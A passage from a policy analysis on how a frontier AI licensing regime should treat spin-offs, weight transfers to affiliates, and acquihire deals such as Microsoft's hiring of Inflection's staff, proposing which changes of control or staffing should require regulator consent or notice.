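**A spin-off** may have no buyer. Suppose Merrow Holdings gives its shares in Merrow Labs to its own shareholders. Labs keeps its researchers and directors, but it loses a parent that had promised to pay for safety, and Merrow Cloud becomes an outside company that still stores the weights. If the law required only buyers to apply for consent, nobody would have to apply. Holdings and Labs should both need consent, and Holdings should stay bound by its undertakings until Labs has replaced the $90 million shutdown guarantee.

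**Moving weights to an affiliate abroad** does not change a developer's shareholders or board, so a rule about owners would not cover it. Suppose Pellan Research sends a usable copy of its weights to a new sister company in another country. The regulator would need to know whether that company accepts inspections and American court orders, and whether the local government could demand the weights. The regulator should decide before the transfer, because it could not be sure of recovering every copy afterward.

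### Deals that move the staff but not the company

In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all the staff of Inflection, which made the Pi chatbot, including its co-founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. It also paid for a nonexclusive license to Inflection's technology. Inflection continued to exist as a company and kept its products and intellectual property. The Competition and Markets Authority had to decide whether this was a merger, and its *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) explains the reasoning.

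Microsoft argued that it had acquired only inputs for its own business. Inflection's employees had resigned and taken individual offers, and the deal did not depend on how many accepted. The license let these employees use what they knew without being sued. Inflection could still sell its technology to others and decide what to do with Pi.

The CMA replied that British merger law looks at a business's activities, not the legal entity behind them. Microsoft had gained a team with established projects and shared know-how that could start work immediately. It could not have assembled such a team by hiring people one at a time. AI technology can quickly become obsolete without a team like this to keep developing it. The CMA concluded that acquiring the core team and its know-how would have been enough for merger law to apply, even without the license. According to the law firm Weil, the CMA had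 not previously considered a hire of this kind in practice. The CMA then cleared the deal because Inflection was not a strong competitor.

The CMA's reasoning would suit an AI regulator well, but the regulator would need to decide sooner. The CMA announced its decision more than five months after the deal, when the team was already working at Microsoft.

Warren and colleagues list several similar deals that followed, including Amazon's with Adept and Google's with Character.AI in 2024. *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory* (Dina, 2026) describes one from August 2026.

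| Deal | Reported payment | Who moved or got an offer | What stayed behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection, March 2024 | About $650 million | Almost all staff, including two co-founders | Pi, the technology and a company with new managers |
| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | $2.4 billion | The chief executive, another co-founder and the research team | The rest of the business, which Cognition bought |
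| Nvidia and Groq, December 2025 | $20 billion, or $17 billion according to Reuters | The founder, the president and other staff | A chip company with new managers |
| Nvidia and Poolside, August 2026 | $6 billion, plus $1 billion for shares | 109 employees | The three founders and their company |

Most of these companies would not have needed a frontier AI license. Groq designs chips, for example, and Windsurf made a coding assistant. Poolside is more relevant because Nvidia licensed the software Poolside used to build AI models and also gained people who knew how to use it.

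An AI regulator would learn little about the Poolside deal from a test based on shares. Nvidia invested $1 billion at a pre-money valuation of $12 billion, which gives it about 7.7% of the company. That is below the 10% at which the regulator might vet an investor. If the regulator applied the Fed's limits on business dealings, it might still presume that Nvidia controls Poolside, since $6 billion is probably a large share of Poolside's revenue. But that would only address who runs Poolside, and the regulator also needs to know what Nvidia can now train.

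Senators and companies disagree about what these deals are for. Warren and Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Nvidia that the Groq deal appeared to be structured to evade antitrust regulators. Nvidia told Reuters that the deal was an example of the American system promoting innovation and rewarding entrepreneurs. Poolside told investors in a letter that its deal is "not an acquisition and it is not an acquihire." An AI regulator does not have to decide who is right, because a deal can leave a lab without a safety team whatever the motive.

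Companies also still buy AI developers outright. The chipmaker AMD agreed to buy the AI developer World Labs for about $8.2 billion in stock, according to Law360's *Latham, Wilson Sonsini Guide AMD's $8.2B World Labs Buy*. A change-of-control rule would cover a purchase like that, but if it covered only such purchases, it would give buyers another reason to hire a developer's staff instead of buying the company.

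### People, weights or shares

Suppose Calder abandons its plan to buy Tarn. Instead it hires 430 of Tarn's 500 researchers and pays for a nonexclusive license that includes a copy of Tarn's model weights. Tarn keeps its shareholders, customers and frontier AI license, but only 12 of the 60 safety staff that the frontier AI license requires.

If the license followed the shares, Tarn would remain licensed for work it could no longer do safely. If it followed the weights, both companies would have a claim to it, and so might a cloud host that stores a copy. Where the researchers work is the best guide to which company can train the next model. But Calder might have weaker security than Tarn, or an owner that the regulator would refuse to approve, so hiring Tarn's researchers should not give it Tarn's license.

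The license should therefore stay with Tarn, and each permission in it should depend on whether Tarn can still do that work:

- **Training.** Tarn must stop frontier training until it shows the regulator that it has enough qualified people.
- **Deployment.** Tarn can keep serving its existing models only if it has people who can monitor and withdraw them. Calder could lend some back for 90 days, much as Microsoft agreed to provide engineers to help Inflection during its transition.
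- **Calder's work.** Calder needs its own license before it trains a frontier model, or changes Tarn's model and releases the result. If it already has one, the regulator should check whether its safety team can handle the extra work.
- **Control.** Anyone who gains the power to direct either license holder needs approval, whether or not any staff or weights move.

Weights matter to safety for longer than to competition. A chatbot may lose its customers within a year if nobody improves it, but a model that can help someone build a biological weapon remains dangerous after the team has left. Tarn's duty to account for every copy of the weights should therefore continue even if it stops work.

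This rule would not stop researchers from leaving Tarn, but it could interfere with their freedom to change jobs. It would make mass departures more harmful to the lab, which might respond with bonuses for staying or contracts that make leaving harder. The regulator should therefore measure whether the remaining staff can do the work, and never ask Tarn to prevent a resignation. It should also count departures over a full year, since Calder could otherwise hire 36 people a month and have all 430 within 12 months without a major announcement.

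### When to reopen the decision

Not every change justifies a new application. The regulator could sort events by how hard they would be to reverse:

| Event | What the license should require |
|---|---|
| Someone gains control of the holder, or a new company takes a place above it | Consent first |
| The group splits, merges, spins off or dissolves the holder | Consent first |
| Usable weights or decryption keys go to another company, at home or abroad | Consent first |
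| Authority over training or halts moves to another company | Consent first |
| A parent, trust or founder wants release from an undertaking | Consent first |
| The holder plans a public listing or a new class of shares | 30 days' notice, with the draft charter |
| A founder pledges controlling shares to a lender | 30 days' notice |
| One buyer makes offers to a tenth of the research or safety staff | Notice within a day of the holder learning of it |
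| A quarter of the research or safety staff leave within a year | Notice within a day, and a new check of staffing |
| Most of the directors change | Notice within a day, with any halt left in place |

The regulator would have to reassess only the functions that the event affects. After a public listing, for example, it might reread the charter but not reinspect the data centers. After a deal like Calder's, it would start by checking the payroll.

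Groups may also change gradually, without any event that requires a filing. Inspectors should look for signs that another company has taken over the work:

- The holder's managers learn about a frontier run after it has started.
- Another company pays most of the researchers or decides their bonuses.
- The holder's engineers need an affiliate's permission to open the weights.
- A buyer's staff still run the holder's systems after the agreed transition has ended.
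- Safety reports go to managers at another company before the holder's own board sees them.
- The holder orders a halt, but the engineers wait for someone else to confirm it.

Any one of these may have an innocent explanation. For instance, staff on loan may stay on another company's payroll but take instructions only from the license holder. If an inspector finds two or three together, the regulator should repeat the practice halt without warning and check whose instructions the engineers follow.
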